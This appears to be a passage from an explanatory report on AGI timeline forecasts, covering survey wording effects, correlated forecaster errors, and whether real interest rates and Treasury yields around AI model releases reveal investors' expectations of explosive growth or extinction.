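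Question wording can also produce differences that no belief about AI would justify. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation, since an occupation is a set of tasks. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but AI Impacts' respondents put it 56 years later, a much larger gap than the 12 years between the Metaculus and AI Impacts dates. Sarma and colleagues say that the later milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability, but this can't fully explain the gap, because the question asks when occupations become automatable, not when employers automate them. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large.

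People disagree a lot even when they answer the same question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* finds that about half the variation in expert forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from differences between experts. For example, the two sources would contribute equally if one expert's forecast were centred on 2040 and another's on 2060, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. When asked whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of the panel gave a probability of at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less.

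### When several sources agree

Sarma and colleagues give crowd forecasts a mixed assessment in a review mostly drafted by language models and checked by researchers. They say the platforms are well calibrated on short, well-specified questions and react faster than yearly surveys. The drawbacks they list are the cost of tying up money, participants who may be unusually keen on technology, and the risk that people with a stake in AI companies will push up a thinly traded price. They consider the general move towards earlier dates a robust signal, but any particular date a weak one.

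According to the review's summary, the methods that agree on this move are independent, but a later chapter warns that forecasters and AI labs share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. The warning is more convincing. For example, Benjamin Todd wrote the 80,000 Hours review of AGI forecasts, which Sarma and colleagues cite for how markets have moved, and he also sits on the LEAP panel.

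Shared errors greatly reduce the value of agreement. Suppose the typical error of a single source is *s* years and the errors of any two sources have a correlation of *c*. The typical error of the average of *n* sources is then

s × √[(1 + (n − 1)c) / n].

With *s* at 10 years, the average of three independent sources is typically wrong by 5.8 years. If the correlation between the sources is 0.7, the average is typically wrong by 8.9 years, which is hardly better than one source. Adding more sources with the same correlation never brings the error below 8.4 years.

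Sarma and colleagues mention one error that all expert forecasts might share, which is that experts tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. The date from AI Impacts' latest survey was 18 years away, which is within this range. But respondents in 2016 put the same milestone 45 years away, so this tendency can't explain why the date has moved.

Forecasts can also affect the outcomes they predict. The review gives the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip companies adopted it as a target, and Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. Early AGI dates may likewise attract money and researchers and so bring AGI closer, or they may alarm governments into slowing it down, in which case a forecast of 2030 could turn out wrong because people believed it. When several forecasts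 move earlier together, part of the reason may be that previous forecasts attracted funding that sped up progress.

### Why AGI should raise interest rates

Chow and colleagues look for evidence of people's beliefs about AI in real interest rates, which are adjusted for inflation. They consider one case in which AI serves human goals and makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, and another in which AI causes human extinction. People who expect to be either far richer or dead in 20 years have little reason to save now. They lend less and try to borrow more, so borrowers have to offer higher rates.

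The standard equation compares a little consumption today with the larger amount that a lender can consume next year. Its simplest approximate form is

r = ρ + δ + γg.

Here *r* is the real interest rate, ρ measures how impatient people are, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If γ is 1, a person who is twice as rich gets half as much benefit from an extra dollar.

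Suppose impatience is 1%, γ is 1, consumption grows by 2% a year and nobody fears extinction. The real interest rate is then 3%. It would be 31% if everyone knew that growth was about to jump to 30%, and 13% if growth stayed at 2% but the chance of extinction was 10% a year.

Interest rates rise much less if investors think explosive growth or extinction is possible but not certain. A bond is worth nothing to an owner who is dead when it pays, and very little to one who is 190 times richer, as she would be after 20 years of 30% annual growth. If *p* is the chance of either outcome in the *h* years before a bond pays out, and we treat the bond as worthless in both cases, its annual yield has to rise by about −ln(1 − *p*)/*h*.

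| Chance that the payment will be worthless | Added to a 10-year yield | Added to a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 40% | 5.1 points | 1.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

In a 2023 blog post that they later turned into a paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low and concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it. Low rates are strong evidence that investors weren't confident of explosive growth or extinction within ten years, but much weaker evidence against a one-in-five chance within 30 years, because that would raise real rates by only 0.7 percentage points.

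### The evidence from bonds

The argument relies on a link between expected growth and real interest rates, which economists have found hard to measure because most bonds aren't protected against inflation. Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and found that higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. Ordinary bonds, combined with professional inflation forecasts for 89 countries, gave similar results. They admit that the pattern in inflation-linked bonds is only a correlation and that its data points overlap. The evidence also covers a much narrower range of growth rates than the argument needs, because no large economy has grown by anything like 30% a year.

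*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US Treasury yields around 15 releases of AI models in 2023 and 2024 from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek. Yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and were still lower 15 trading days after the release. Yields on inflation-linked and corporate bonds fell similarly. If a new model makes investors expect explosive growth or extinction sooner, yields should rise.

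In a simplified version of their model, the average release reduced the yearly chance investors gave to extinction or extreme abundance by 0.132 percentage points, or reduced the growth they expected by 0.132/γ points, or did some of both. Investors may have hoped for more from each AI model than they got. Bond prices can't show whether investors became less hopeful or less afraid, because extinction and extreme abundance have the same effect on the value of a future payment.

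The declines are large enough to raise doubts about their cause. Fifteen of them would add up to 1.8 percentage points in two years if all had lasted. The period from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after it is about six weeks. Many releases came closer together than that, so the same economic news could affect yields around several of them. Three releases came in November and December 2023, when yields fell sharply because investors expected the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi check whether chance could produce such a pattern, but their test for long-term bonds assumes that release dates are effectively random.

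Roytburg reports that bonds also moved little after GPT-6 Astra launched and Huang posted about it in September 2026. When trading resumed after the holiday weekend, shares in CoreWeave, which rents computing power to OpenAI, rose 15%, while Nvidia fell 2%.

Share prices are harder to interpret than bond prices. Growth from AI could raise a company's profits, but higher interest rates would make those future profits worth less today, and a risk of extinction would lower the share price too. Basil Halperin, who co-wrote the interest-rate argument, told Roytburg that AGI could in theory make Nvidia's shares fall. A 2% drop in one day therefore can't show whether investors believed Huang.

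### Why rates might not reveal AGI beliefs

Few investors may expect explosive growth. Halperin helped run a survey of groups ranging from the public to AI researchers, and most expected AI to add about half a percentage point to yearly growth. By his rule of thumb, one extra point of growth adds about one point to real rates, so this expectation would raise them by about half a point. Suppose investors with 5% of the money were certain that AI would make saving worthless within 30 years, and everyone else thought it impossible. If prices reflected investors' average belief, weighted by wealth, 30-year yields would rise by less than 0.2 points, too little for anyone to notice.

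People who expect AGI soon could bet against bonds, but they would profit only if rates rose while money was still useful to them. Someone who expects other investors to ignore AI until the last moment has little reason to make that bet.

Rates also change for reasons unrelated to AGI. Roytburg reports that real rates have risen by three to four percentage points since 2021. Halperin attributes some of this rise to spending on data centres, which has reached about 2% of US economic output a year. Companies that borrow to build data centres push up rates even if they expect good profits but no explosive economic growth. Someone using the equation alone could therefore interpret the rise as a large increase in the expected chance of transformative AI.

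The effect can even reverse, because people save more when the future becomes riskier, and this can outweigh the effect of higher expected growth. Suppose γ is 2, people aren't impatient, and everyone expects consumption to grow by 2%. The real rate is then about 4%. If news about AI makes a 25% gain and a 15% loss in consumption equally likely, expected growth rises to 5%, but the rate falls to about −1% because people want savings in case of a loss. Andrews and Farboodi accept that this can happen in principle, but they find that changes in uncertainty don't seem to explain the falls they measured.

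Competition for wealth before transformative AI arrives could instead push interest rates up, according to *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025). Low rates would then be stronger evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI soon.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. AI might make more of what people already buy, in which case an extra dollar would matter less to them, but it might also create products that no amount of money can buy today. Someone who expects an expensive treatment for ageing to go on sale in 2040 has a good reason to save for it, and if enough people did so, real interest rates would fall.
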